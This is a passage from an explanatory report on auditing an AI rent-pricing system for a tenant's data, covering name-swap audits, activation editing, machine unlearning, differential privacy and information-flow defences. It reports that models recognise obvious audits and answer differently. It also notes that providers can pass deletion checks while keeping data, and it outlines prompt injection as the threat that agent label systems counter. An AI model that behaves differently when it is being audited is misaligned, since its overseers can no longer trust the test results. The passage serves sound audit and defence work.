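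For Ana, the auditor should swap names on files with few details as well as on full ones. The system will probably use her income if the file states it, but if the file doesn't cover whether she resists rent increases, the system might draw on the newspaper story about her fight to stay. However, Ana is much less famous than anyone in the study, and even among those people the effect depended on exposure. For occupation, it was 30.7 points for figures with sustained public attention and 7.3 points for those who had attracted only a month of it.

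A swap should change only the name. In the main experiment by Keita and colleagues, the male and female résumés had the same work history but different descriptive words, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. The male versions received higher average salary estimates in all ten combinations of model and recruiter role, by 0.98 to 2.82 percent. A follow-up with 300 résumés and four models tested the wording and the stated gender separately. The male-coded words raised the estimate in all eight combinations, but a man's name, title and pronouns did so reliably in only four.

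Even a perfect name swap tests only the effect of the name. If the system built its forecast from Ana's letters, the forecast would be the same under any name, so the two offers would match even if the forecast had determined both.

### Associations that do not reach the decision

An auditor who finds that the system associates Ana's name with stubbornness still needs the swaps to test whether this affects her rent. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested whether a model's associations with a name predict their effect on its decisions, using 30 Chilean surnames. Ten were typical of the elite, ten were common, and ten were merely rare, to separate status from unusualness. Eight models first had to distribute 100 probability points among possible schools and universities, ranked by status, for a person with each surname. They then scored candidates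 in 192 invented cases, such as university admission and legal aid, in which only the name changed.

Seven of the eight models clearly associated elite surnames with higher status than common ones. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the largest gap, 62.1 points, but its average scores for the two groups in the matched decisions differed by only 0.01 points. The correlation between the strength of the association and its effect on decisions was 0.20, which is very uncertain with only eight models. Across 80 combinations of model and surname pair, the correlation was 0.065, also indistinguishable from zero.

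Abdullah X also set a margin in advance, counting a model as neutral only if its results ruled out an effect larger than 0.10 standard deviations. Five of the eight models met this standard, and two of the other three failed because their results were too imprecise. A company that says its system ignores Ana's name should have to pass a test of this kind, with a margin that the tenants' association accepts beforehand. However, the invented cases gave the models plenty of relevant evidence, which may have left little for a surname to add. Wang and Song found that names matter more when the file lacks such evidence.

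How the auditor looks for an effect also matters. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, built 14,000 conversations from templates to see how three small open models respond to stereotyped cues. In some, the user never stated a race but mentioned foods, hobbies and other things stereotypically associated with one. After cues associated with Asian people, probes on Gemma 2 classified the user as Asian 98.8 percent of the time, compared with 7.4 percent after neutral conversations. For Llama 3.1 the figures were 24.6 percent and zero. But when the user asked directly about their own demographics, the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2 percent of answers.

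Indirect requests sometimes revealed more than direct questions. Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop when asked for a story about the user at a festival of their own culture. This is another reason to examine the lease offer itself instead of asking the system about Ana.

### Editing the forecast itself

If the system saves its forecast in a database, the auditor can change six percent to two and rerun the offer. If the forecast exists only in the activations, the auditor has to edit those. Karvonen and Marks did this for race and gender in four open models:

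1. They ran the model on texts about people from each of two groups and averaged the activations for each group.
2. They used the difference between the averages to find the direction u, scaled to length 1, along which the groups differ.
3. They located the midpoint b between the two groups on that direction.
4. While the model read a résumé, they moved each activation v to the midpoint, using v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

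If one group averages 3 in this direction and the other averages 1, the edit sets every résumé to 2. Differences in interview rates between the groups, which had reached 11 percentage points in these models, usually fell below one point and always below 2.5. The edit also worked when the applicant's college, such as the historically Black Howard University, revealed their race. Swapping names would have missed any effect of race inferred from the college.

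To test whether the forecast influenced the offer, the auditor would find the direction that separates tenants with low forecasts from those with high ones. They would then move Ana's reading from six percent to two and see whether the offer drops. If it does, the lower forecast may have caused the drop, or the edit may just have disrupted the system. In the study by Karvonen and Marks, edits lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) controls for disruption with edits in random directions and in directions from probes trained on shuffled labels. If those edits move Ana's offer just as much, the drop isn't evidence that the system used her forecast.

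If the offer stays the same after the edit, the auditor may have edited the wrong layer. In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, Okamoto and Sarti (2026) had a Llama model play both sides of 28 conversations about planning research, with speakers ranging from a high-school student to a professor. A probe read the other speaker's expertise best at layer 8 of 80, with 79 percent accuracy against 25 percent for guessing. They then added the difference in activations between two levels of expertise at various layers and measured how much of it reached the last layer. Only 1 percent did from layer 8, compared with 86 percent from layer 36, even though the probe could barely read expertise by then. The study used one model and a small set of artificial conversations, but it shows that an auditor who edits only where the probe works best could wrongly clear the company.

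Edits can also backfire. When Neplenbroek and colleagues used their probes to push the models toward having no information about the user, the answers to indirect requests mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. An edit can also change what a tool reads without changing the system's behavior, as the decoder-guided edits in the previous section showed.

### What 300 unchanged offers would establish

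Suppose the auditor draws 300 renewal requests at random from the landlord's records and runs each one twice, once with Ana's name and once with a matched control name, keeping the system's random choices the same in both runs. Suppose also that the offer is identical in all 300 pairs. If a swap changes the offer with probability p, the chance of seeing no change in 300 independent pairs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which equals 5 percent when p is 0.0099. The auditor can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the name changes the offer in fewer than about 1 percent of such requests.

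That bound leaves room for small or rare effects. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared how 14 models treated applicants of different races, using more than 24,000 pairs of applications per model. The statistically significant gaps ranged from 0.37 to 3.01 percentage points. If a name changed the outcome in 0.37 percent of pairs, 300 swaps would show no change about one time in three. A rule that applied to only one request in a thousand, such as those made when an apartment in the building had stood empty for six months, would go undetected about three times in four. No number of swaps can establish noninterference, a guarantee that changing the protected information never changes the output.

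An auditor can also miss small effects that add up over time. If the auditor ignores differences of less than one percentage point, a forecast that adds half a point to every rent increase will never count as having changed a decision. If Ana's rent starts at $1,500 a month, she will pay $109 more a month after ten annual increases of 4.5 percent instead of 4 percent. By the end of the tenth year, she will have paid about $6,400 extra.

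The forecast may also influence something other than the rent. The system might never mention a hardship discount because it predicts that Ana would accept one. Or it might ask Ana, but not her neighbors, whether she is looking for a job elsewhere, and then base the offer on her answer. A name swap would miss this influence because it keeps the case file fixed, including the answer that the forecast led the system to seek. The auditor should start from Ana's first contact with the system and compare the questions, the options and their order, as well as the final figure, because different outputs can give different impressions. In the main study by Keita and colleagues, the salary gap always ran in the same direction, but the first job recommended was managerial only 0.5 to 2 percentage points more often for the male versions.

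Finally, the system may recognize the audit. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five models with 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage in which the applications differed only in the name. The models almost always recognized an audit when its purpose was obvious. They also declared a tie whenever two applications had the same content, whether the difference was race or a hobby. A tie in such a test is therefore poor evidence about how a model treats race elsewhere. Being listed first helped a candidate as much as any demographic effect the study measured, so the auditor should also vary the order.

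Realistic detail can also change a test's result. Karvonen and Marks found that instructions against bias almost eliminated racial and gender gaps in simple tests, but gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared when the prompt described a real company or told the model to accept only the top 10 percent of applicants. The auditor should therefore replay the landlord's real requests, preferably from before anyone announced the audit, and mix the altered copies into ordinary traffic. This works only if the company has kept both the requests and the model that answered them. Keita and colleagues had to leave GPT-3.5 out of their follow-up because OpenAI had retired it, and an auditor who asks about a rent increase from two years ago may also find that the model is no longer available.

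## Auditing the deletion of a person's data

Suppose the company had *fine-tuned* its model (trained it further) on thousands of tenants' letters, including Ana's. When the name swaps show that her name raises her rent, Ana uses her right to erasure to ask the company to delete her data. The company deletes her letters from its files in an afternoon. Removing their influence from the model is harder, because its weights have no entry for Ana that anyone could find and erase.

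*Machine unlearning* means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. The data to remove are called the *forget set*, which here is Ana's letters. Unlearning succeeds if the changed model behaves like the *retrained reference*, the model the company would get by training from scratch without the letters.

*Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu et al., 2025) divides the methods into exact and approximate ones. Exact unlearning produces the retrained reference or something equivalent. The company could retrain everything, or it could split the letters in advance into, say, 20 groups, train a separate model on each and combine their outputs. If all of Ana's letters are in one group, the company has to retrain only that group's model. Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights instead. The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs training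 in reverse on the forget set, so that Ana's sentences become less likely. This takes much less computation, so most companies will prefer it. The auditor then has to find out how close the result is to the retrained reference, even though nobody has trained that reference.

### What a certificate promises

*Certified unlearning* comes with a proved limit on the difference between the two. Training involves chance, so the unlearned model U and the reference R are both random. For every set S of possible models, the proof must show that

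Pr(U in S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(R in S) + δ

and that the same holds with U and R exchanged. Smaller values of ε and δ mean a closer match.

S could be the set of all models that fail some test for traces of Ana's letters. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses this to limit how well any such test can work. A test raises a false alarm if it flags a model that never saw the letters, and it detects leftover influence if it flags the model that saw and then unlearned them. When δ = 0, the detection rate is at most e^ε times the false alarm rate. If ε is 0.1 and the false alarm rate is 5 percent, the detection rate is at most about 5.5 percent, so the test is nearly useless. Exchanging U and R gives another limit, which matters when ε is larger. The table shows the lower of the two.

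| ε | Highest possible detection rate with 5% false alarms |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 13.6% |
| 2 | 36.9% |
| 3 | 95.3% |
| 50 | Practically 100% |

At ε = 50, the certificate is compatible with a test that nearly always finds traces of the letters, so it promises Ana nothing.

If ε is small, running more tests on the same model doesn't help much, because the limit ε sets on a single test also applies to several tests combined. If ten independent tests each have a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40 percent. At ε = 0.1, the chance that at least one test detects leftover influence is then at most 44 percent.

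The company has a reason to choose a large ε, since stricter unlearning tends to make the model less accurate. Lin and colleagues treat the company and the regulator as players in a game. In this game, the company weakens its unlearning as the share of data it has to delete grows.

### Testing the promise with random deletions

A certificate is only as good as its assumptions, so the auditor will want to check it by experiment. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, published a procedure for this in July 2026:

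1. Set aside a pool of data, divide it into batches and pick half of the batches at random.
2. Train a model on the remaining data plus the chosen half, then use the unlearning method to remove the chosen half.
3. Using only the unlearned model's outputs, guess which batches the model trained on and which it never saw. Skip the most uncertain ones.
4. Count the correct guesses, then repeat with a new random choice.
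5. Calculate how large ε must be, with 95 percent confidence, to allow that many correct guesses.

The procedure bases its guesses on practice rounds with known answers, in which it records the unlearned model's confidence on each item in either case. After perfect unlearning, about half of the guesses would be right.

Sarmasarkar and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 categories, and on dialogue from Shakespeare's plays. For methods without a valid certificate, the image pool contained 4,500 images, each its own batch, and the procedure made 3,000 guesses per round. These are the lower bounds on ε when the pool was a random sample of the images:

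| Unlearning method | Certificate | Images | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model clipping (noisy training steps with limited weights) | Yes | About 0 | Not tested |
| Hessian-based correction of the weights | Only under an assumption that fails here | 142.5 | 4.18 |
| Gradient ascent on the forget set | No | 79.5 | 0.17 |
| Further training on the remaining data | No | 81.5 | 16.06 |

The procedure can refute a certificate of deletion, as the Hessian-based method shows. The method's proof assumes that the training problem is convex, which roughly means that it has a single valley for training to descend into. Neural networks don't satisfy this assumption, and the resulting model was easier to tell apart than any of the others, so the experiment would have refuted a certificate based on this proof if the company had advertised one.

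Getting only about two thirds of the 3,000 guesses right is enough for a bound near 80, because ε covers the whole pool at once. The trace left by any one image could be much fainter than that bound suggests.

This procedure can refute a deletion guarantee, but a low bound does not confirm one. For model clipping, the bound stayed near zero even when the stated ε was 100,000, which allows almost any amount of leftover influence. Either the method deletes data far more thoroughly than its certificate guarantees, or the test is too weak to detect the remaining influence. The test is certainly weak, because for certified methods it used only six large batches, and even perfect guesses in ten rounds would not have raised the bound above about 4. In a much simpler problem with a single weight, the best test found a bound of 4.4 where the certificate allowed 20.

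The other obstacle is the amount of computation required. The uncertified methods took 60 rounds of training and unlearning each, and the design for model clipping requires about 1,100. This many rounds was feasible because the models were tiny (the Shakespeare model has 825,220 weights). No outsider could run that many on a frontier model, and hardly any developer would. The company could test its method on a small model instead, but the result might not hold for the large model that sets Ana's rent.

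Certificates are also hard to obtain for useful models. Another certified method in the study, rewind-to-delete, has a proof that covers only one style of training, and the image model trained that way reached about 4 percent accuracy, compared with 1 percent for random guessing.

### What counts as forgotten

Membership inference, which requires less computation, uses a model's behavior to infer whether a given record was in its training data. The auditor compares how well the model predicts Ana's deleted letters with how well it predicts letters that were never in its training data. Auditors usually report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen deleted record scores higher than a randomly chosen record the model was never trained on. An AUC of 0.5 means that the test can't distinguish the two groups, and many people take this as proof that the model no longer retains the deleted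 data.

Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, tested this score on models that had never trained on the deleted records. They fine-tuned two small language models on 1,000 texts, then retrained the same base models without 200 of them. With research abstracts, the retrained models scored 0.47, close to chance, as they should. With books, they scored 0.12 and 0.26, so the test would have rejected a perfect deletion.

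This is probably because the deleted and unseen books came from different collections, and the test was picking up that difference. When Gulati and Wunder used unseen books from the same collection for one of the models, its score rose from 0.26 to 0.52. Ana's auditor should therefore compare her letters with letters the company never used, written by similar tenants to the same landlord. It would also help to try the test on at least a few retrained references before trusting it.

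A score near 0.5 can also come from damage to the model as a whole, so it doesn't prove that the model has selectively forgotten Ana's letters. Gulati and Wunder tested seven strengths of a method that alternates gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the rest. Four of the resulting models scored close to chance on average, but their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, had risen by a factor of between 13 and 49 million on the text they were supposed to keep.

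Gulati and Wunder therefore required the same model to meet three conditions: a membership score near chance, a change on the deleted records at least half as large as retraining would cause with little change elsewhere, and at most a 10 percent loss of predictive quality. No setting of the three approximate methods they tried met all three conditions on the research abstracts, where the membership test was valid, but the retrained references did. The result covers models of 1 to 1.5 billion weights, and other settings or larger models might do better.

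### Evidence that a company can build in

Ana also wants some proof that the company acted on her request. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, added this to the usual criteria and compared eleven unlearning methods on four:

- *Forgetting*: the model no longer gives the deleted facts.
- *Retention*: it still gives the others.
- *Leakage*: an outsider who sees only its answers can't tell which data someone asked to delete. Odd or evasive answers about Ana would give her request away.
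- *Auditability*: the company, which has both the original and the unlearned model, can show a clear difference between them on the deleted data and little difference on the rest.

The study measured auditability by how much unlearning lowered the probability the model assigned to each answer. Its main comparison used TOFU, a set of 4,000 question-and-answer pairs about 200 invented authors. No method satisfied all four criteria. Eight were auditable, seven made the model forget the targeted data well, and four resisted leakage, but only one preserved enough of the model's other knowledge.

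Tiwary and colleagues then proposed a remedy that can be added to any of these methods. If the difference between the two models is too small, they train the unlearned model until the probability it assigns to the deleted answers is about 400 times lower per word than the original's. This makes the deletion easy to demonstrate but also easier for outsiders to notice, so they don't let the unlearned model answer users. The original model drafts each answer, and the unlearned model only helps to screen it. If the original assigns a draft a much higher probability than the unlearned model does, the system rejects the draft and generates another without the words that carried its content.

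Averaged over the eleven methods, the scores changed as follows. Higher is better in every column, so a high leakage score means little leakage.

| Test | Forgetting | Retention | Leakage | Auditability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented authors, before | 0.904 | 0.631 | 0.753 | 0.944 |
| Invented authors, after | 0.927 | 0.955 | 0.993 | 0.997 |
| News articles, before | 0.575 | 0.569 | 0.769 | 0.846 |
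| News articles, after | 0.887 | 0.380 | 0.833 | 0.993 |

On the news articles, the screen also blocked many answers it should have let through, probably because the deleted and retained articles were so similar.

Suppose Ana's landlord adopts this system. The company can show her an accurate auditability score of 0.997. That score means a second model assigns a low probability to the text of her letters, which the company may have trained it to do for the audit. The original model, which retains everything it learned from her letters, still drafts the rent offers. If its weights contain a model of Ana, the company's claim to store no model of her is false.

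The screen might not stop a forecast either. It rejects text that the two models rate very differently, such as a sentence from Ana's letters. A prediction that she will accept six percent, if phrased like a prediction about any other tenant, could get similar ratings from both models and pass. The auditor should therefore ask which weights generate the answers before looking at any score.

### Forgotten facts that return

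Even if the company deploys the unlearned model, it will probably keep training it, and further training can bring deleted facts back. In a 2025 test, Hu and colleagues took a model that had unlearned a passage from a Harry Potter novel and trained it on general descriptions of the characters. The model then reproduced the passage, even though the descriptions did not contain it.

The obvious explanation is that related subject matter jogs the model's memory. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found that the form of the new text matters more. They had a Llama model unlearn ten of the invented authors in TOFU, until it no longer gave their names when asked, for example, for the full name of the author born in Kuwait City on a certain date. They then trained it further in one of two ways:

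- On other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born. These questions and answers contained the authors' names.
- On questions that asked for names in the same format, but about different authors.

After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the first kind of training restored none of the deleted names, even after many steps, while the second kind restored some after only a few. The SCRUB method had suppressed the names fastest, but the second kind of training restored them completely. Yoon and colleagues found that training on questions in the same format changes the weights in much the same direction as training on the deleted questions.

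Suppose the company deletes Ana's letters in June and trains the model in July on new files that all follow the same template, each stating a tenant's name and the largest increase the tenant accepted. The model could easily produce Ana's figure again, even though none of the new files mentions her. An audit of the June model would not cover the July one, so the auditor should test the model again after every update, or train a copy on similar files as part of the first audit.

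The right comparison is a model retrained without the person's data and then given the same additional training, because even that model might learn to guess the missing fact from the new files. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) uses this comparison for models of knowledge graphs, which are databases of linked facts. The comparison is possible with small models and invented people, but rarely with real people, because it would mean retraining a large model without any of the documents that mention them.

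RWKU, a 2024 benchmark, asks models to forget real, famous people. Yoon and colleagues used it and two other benchmarks to recheck an earlier finding that training on closely related text restores the most forgotten information. The earlier tests had given the related text more training steps. With equal steps, its advantage largely disappeared, and on the Harry Potter benchmark even meaningless filler text restored about as much. These tests measured how far a model's answers returned to the original model's wording, but did not compare them with those of a model retrained without the data. Famous people also appear in many more documents than Ana, who appears in perhaps a dozen, so the results are weak evidence of how easily facts about her would return.

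Some newer methods resist relearning better. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) argues that existing methods mostly change the dominant patterns in a model's activations, which further training easily restores. Its method targets the minor patterns, and less of the deleted knowledge came back. Yoon and colleagues reduced relearning by rephrasing the forget set in many ways before unlearning it. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) used the harsher test of training on the forget set itself. Models unlearned with its method relearned the deleted answers more slowly than those unlearned with three common methods, but still faster than a retrained reference model.

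### Why the weights cannot prove a deletion

Comparing the company's weights with those of a retrained reference can't show an auditor whether a person's data was deleted, even if the auditor has white-box access and the two sets of weights match exactly. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) showed why in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*.

A company's model might have a single weight, the average rent increase that tenants have accepted. Two neighbors accepted 4 and 6 percent, and Ana accepted 5. The average is 5 percent with or without Ana's data. If she asks the company to delete her data, it can do nothing and still have exactly the weight that retraining without her data would give. An auditor who sees only the weight can't tell whether the company used Ana's data, or whether it did anything about her request.

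Each training step changes a large network's weights according to the average effect of a small batch of examples, and different batches can have almost the same average. Thudi and colleagues showed for standard models and datasets that training with or without a given record can produce the same weights, up to small numerical errors. They conclude that unlearning is a property of the procedure that produced the weights. The most a company can prove is that it ran a particular algorithm on particular data, and for that it needs evidence that outsiders can check, such as a cryptographic proof.

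Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* that a dishonest provider can pass existing checks while keeping the information it claims to have deleted. Xue and colleagues point out that the same model may pass one check and fail another, so a provider can also mislead without faking anything, by publishing only the favorable results. The tenants' association should therefore choose the checks before the company runs any of them.

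### A perfect deletion can leave the forecast intact

Ana wants the system to stop predicting how much rent she will put up with. The retrained reference, which has been the ideal so far, may still be able to predict this, so a model that resembles it may not give her what she asked for.

In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) distinguish *removal* (eliminating the influence of certain training data on the weights) from *suppression* (keeping certain content out of the outputs), two goals that people often confuse. Removal does not guarantee suppression, because models generalize from the data that remain. A developer could remove every copyrighted picture of Spiderman from the training data and still have a model that produces a close likeness. They argue this from how such models work and did not measure forecasts of individuals, but the argument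 applies directly to Ana.

In the second section's invented calculation, three facts from Ana's letters raised her predicted chance of accepting a six percent increase from 60 to 82 percent. If the original model had learned those facts in training, deletion might change its forecasts like this:

| What the landlord supplies | Original model | Retrained reference |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's name and city | 82% | 60% |
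| Her name, her city and the three facts | 82% | 82% |

The deletion works in the first row, where the forecast falls back to the group baseline. It makes no difference in the second row, because the landlord still has the letters and the reference still has the other tenants' data.

The first row may also be too optimistic. The forget set contains the letters Ana wrote, but probably not the newspaper story about her fight to stay or a neighbor's email saying she would never leave. A reference trained on those could still connect the facts with her name. The company could add them to the forget set if it found them all, but it can't add the general pattern that tenants who fight to stay tend to accept increases. Bogen and colleagues note that removal works only on separate pieces of data, not on patterns a model has learned across many of them.

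The company has to suppress the forecast itself, for instance with a filter that blocks predictions about Ana. Bogen and colleagues expect any such filter to be imperfect, because nobody can anticipate everything users will ask or do with the answers. The landlord could ask about "the nurse in apartment 12" without naming Ana.

Suppression can even make a deletion look worse. Suppose the retrained reference, given Ana's letters, predicts 73 percent of her choices, and the company limits its own model to at most 60 percent. With enough of her choices, a test could tell the two models apart, and under certified unlearning that difference would count against the company, even though Ana wanted it. A company that promises both deletion and suppression should let the auditor check the deletion before it adds the filter. The auditor can then put the forecasting questions from the third section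 to the filtered system, with Ana's letters in the prompt.

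## Limiting what the system can learn about a person, and proving it

The company could try to prevent a forecast of Ana instead of searching for one afterward. It could keep her data out of training, stop the system from reading her letters, or limit how much any one person's data can change the model. The auditor would then check that these limits held, which may be easier than checking that no forecast exists anywhere in the system.

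### Noninterference

Computer security has an exact definition of what it means for information to have no effect, which Goguen and Meseguer (1982) called *noninterference* in *Security Policies and Security Models*. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does changes what the second group can see. Deleting the first group's commands from any possible sequence of commands must leave what the second group sees unchanged.

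Language models randomize, so for them the comparison has to be between probabilities. *HyperPCTL* (2018), which introduces a logic for stating such requirements, describes the probabilistic version: every pattern of visible outputs must be equally likely whatever the secret is. Let r be Ana's record, x everything else the system receives, and o an output that her landlord can see. Noninterference requires that

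Pr(o | r, x) = Pr(o | r′, x)

for every o, every x and every alternative record r′, including a blank one. The system must therefore produce the same distribution of rent offers with Ana's record as without it.

Tschantz, Datta and colleagues proved in *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (2014) that a system violates noninterference exactly when the protected input can have a causal effect on the visible output while all other inputs stay fixed, so the name swaps in the fifth section are tests for interference. They also proved that outsiders who control few of the program's inputs and can't see the program itself cannot detect such effects with certainty. These outsiders must rely on statistical evidence, and a guarantee has to come from how the company builds the system.

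Even a perfect guarantee for Ana's record would not stop the system from forecasting her behavior from someone else's record. Suppose her sister rents in the same building and once wrote to the landlord that Ana had fought to stay and has a child in school nearby. Given those two facts, Ana's chance of accepting a six percent rent increase rises from 60 to 90 percent, using the invented percentages from the second section. The system can ignore Ana's record, forecast 90 percent in both runs and pass the test.

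The company could protect the sister's record too, but a neighbor's email might contain the same facts. Even without that email, the neighbors' own leases might show that 75 percent of tenants in the building accept. This is only a group baseline, but the landlord can still use it to set Ana's rent. Goguen and Meseguer acknowledged that their approach does not cover inferring forbidden information from permitted information, which they called the aggregation problem.

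Noninterference is also stricter than Ana needs. The building's vacancy rate depends slightly on whether she has a lease, so a system that uses the vacancy rate to set rents violates noninterference, even though it forecasts nothing about her.

### Filtering the training data

The most direct limit is to remove all text about Ana from the training data, since a model can't memorize a letter it wasn't trained on. But this text is hard to find, because a filter that searches for her name will miss "the nurse who took her landlord to court after the flood."

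Zhao, Li and Wang (2022), in *Provably Confidential Language Modelling*, developed a training method that allows for an imperfect filter:

1. Delete repeated sentences, so that a secret that appears many times in the same words remains only once.
2. Run a screening program that replaces whatever it recognizes as confidential with a blank.
3. Run a second, more cautious screener that flags every sentence that might still contain a secret.
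4. Train normally on the unflagged sentences, and train on the flagged ones with added noise.

Their guarantee compares the resulting model with one trained on data in which the secret was blank. As in certified unlearning, a number ε limits how far apart the two can be. If the noisy training alone achieves ε and the first screener misses a fraction γ of secrets, the limit for a secret drawn at random improves to

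ln(1 + γ(e^ε − 1))

With ε = 2 and a screener that misses one secret in ten, this is about 0.5, but that is an average over secrets. If the screener misses Ana's secret, her protection is still only ε = 2. If the second screener also misses it, the model trains on it without any protection.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on customer-service dialogues, where secrets such as order numbers are easy to define. Ana's determination to stay is harder to mark because it could appear as a complaint about a previous eviction, a question about school districts or a joke between neighbors.

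### Labels that follow the information

The company can also control what the system reads and where the results go. *Information-flow control* attaches a label to each piece of data and carries the label along as the system uses the data. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built a version for AI agents, called FIDES, at Microsoft. Its main purpose is to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads, but it can also keep information confidential:

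1. Each tool labels the data it returns with the set of people who may read it.
2. When the agent combines two pieces of data, only people who may read both may read the result.
3. Before the agent sends anything, ordinary program code checks the label against the recipients and blocks the message if any of them lacks permission.

Suppose only Ana and the repairs office can read her letters, and only the landlord and the repairs office can read the tenant database. If the agent combines information from both, only the repairs office can read the result. The agent can arrange for a plumber, but it can't send the landlord a summary that draws on the letters. The check doesn't depend on the language model's judgment, so nobody can get around it by manipulating the model.

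Once a model has read the letters, nobody can tell exactly which parts of its later output depend on them, so FIDES applies the letters' label to everything the model writes from then on. This can lead to what *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls "label explosion", in which every piece of data eventually carries every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything.

FIDES reduces this problem by storing restricted data in variables that the main model can pass to tools without reading them. If the main model needs information from the variables, it can query a second model that has no tools and must respond in a fixed format. A company may allow a yes-or-no answer because it reveals only one bit of information. Even that could be too much in Ana's case, because "Will she accept six percent?" is a yes-or-no question.

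*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that separates the two models from the start. A privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A quarantined model extracts values from the untrusted documents. An interpreter runs the program and records the sources and permitted readers of every value. *CaMeLoT* adds a check before the program runs, which translates the program into a diagram of all the paths it could take and tests rules against every path. An auditor could use this check to require that no path leads from Ana's letters to the tool that sets her rent. The check may reject some harmless programs because the translation errs on the side of caution.

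These systems guarantee less than noninterference. Costa and colleagues prove *explicit secrecy*, which covers data that the agent copies or transforms but not information revealed by its choice of actions. If the agent reads Ana's letters and then chooses between a tool that sends a standard offer and one that sends a discount, its choice can reveal the forecast even though neither offer contains a word from the letters. Costa and colleagues consider noninterference too restrictive for general use because it would essentially stop an agent from sending anything to outsiders after it had read something secret. Noninterference is still a reasonable requirement for a rent offer, because the landlord can have the offer written in a session that never opens the letters.

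Labels also don't cover what the model learned in training. FIDES treats the model as trusted and public, so if the weights contain the newspaper story about Ana, the system can use it without triggering any check.

Later systems come closer to Ana's problem. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that labels each sensitive record with its owner and checks every attempt to write or share something. In the paper's tests, at most 3.3 percent of protected items leaked, while the agent kept 72.4 percent of its usefulness on legitimate tasks, compared with 75.9 percent for the best alternative. One step still relies on a language model, which compares the proposed output with the protected records and decides whether it reveals them. This check would probably catch a sentence from Ana's letters but could easily miss an offer of six percent.

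### Separate memories

Many assistants keep memories from one conversation to the next. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) surveys how three systems keep different users' memories separate. ChatGPT and Claude tie each memory to the account of the user who created it. Mem0, a memory service for developers, stores all users' memories in the same database and filters each search by the user's identifier. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) extends this separation to the conversation, tool results and the record of past information flows, so that one user's actions cannot affect another's session.

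This would help Ana if she and her landlord used the same assistant, because what she told it about her savings would stay in her account. But these systems separate users, and in the landlord's account Ana is a subject, not a user. The landlord's assistant can remember every letter she has sent and every offer she has accepted, and the separation keeps other users from seeing those notes but not the landlord. To restrict the notes, the company would have to label those about each tenant and preserve the labels between sessions. *SPA* (2026) develops information-flow control for agents that persist across requests.

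### Differential privacy

Filters and labels depend on someone recognizing which data are about Ana. *Differential privacy* avoids this by limiting the influence of every record, whatever it contains. Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, give the standard definition. Let A be a training procedure and D and D′ any two datasets that differ in a single record. Then A is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible models,

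Pr(A(D) in S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(A(D′) in S)

If ε is zero, the record makes no difference, which is noninterference for that record. To achieve a small ε in a neural network, developers usually cap each record's effect on every training step and add random noise. This method usually also requires a small extra allowance, δ, as in certified unlearning.

The guarantee can be valuable because it holds for every prompt, including ones an auditor would never think to try, which no amount of questioning could establish. Suppose a company treats everything Ana wrote as one record and trains with differential privacy at ε = 1 and a negligible δ. If a model trained without her record would give her date of birth correctly once in 35,000 tries, the company's model can do so at most e (about 2.7) times as often, or about once in 13,000 tries.

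But the strength of the guarantee for a person depends on what counts as a record. If each document is a separate record and Ana wrote twelve, the guarantee weakens from ε for one document to 12ε for all of them together. Protecting a person requires grouping everything she wrote into one record, which is difficult when the text comes from the open web and nobody knows who wrote what.

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter Google model that was, at its release, the largest open-weight language model trained from the start with differential privacy. Its privacy guarantee holds for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, with an ε of at most 2. If twelve such sequences mention Ana, the bound on ε for all of them together is 24. That bound allows the twelve sequences to make a given output about 26 billion (e^24) times more likely, so it gives her no meaningful protection.

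Google's team also warns about the common shortcut of adding privacy protections only when fine-tuning an existing model. If Ana's company did this with its tenants' letters, it would give the letters some protection but leave the newspaper story in the original training data unprotected.

Privacy also makes models less accurate. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) compares VaultGemma with two models trained without such protection, Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's much older GPT-2. The scores are the average percentage of facts in a model's answers that were correct:

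| Topic | Gemma 3 (1 billion weights) | VaultGemma (1 billion) | GPT-2 (1.5 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 51.9 | 43.2 | 27.7 |
| Science | 50.4 | 39.5 | 39.1 |

On science, VaultGemma, the private model, did hardly better than GPT-2 from 2019. Gemma 3 also has a newer design than the Gemma 2 series, whose data VaultGemma used, so privacy may not account for the whole gap between Gemma 3 and VaultGemma.

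### The smoker who took no part

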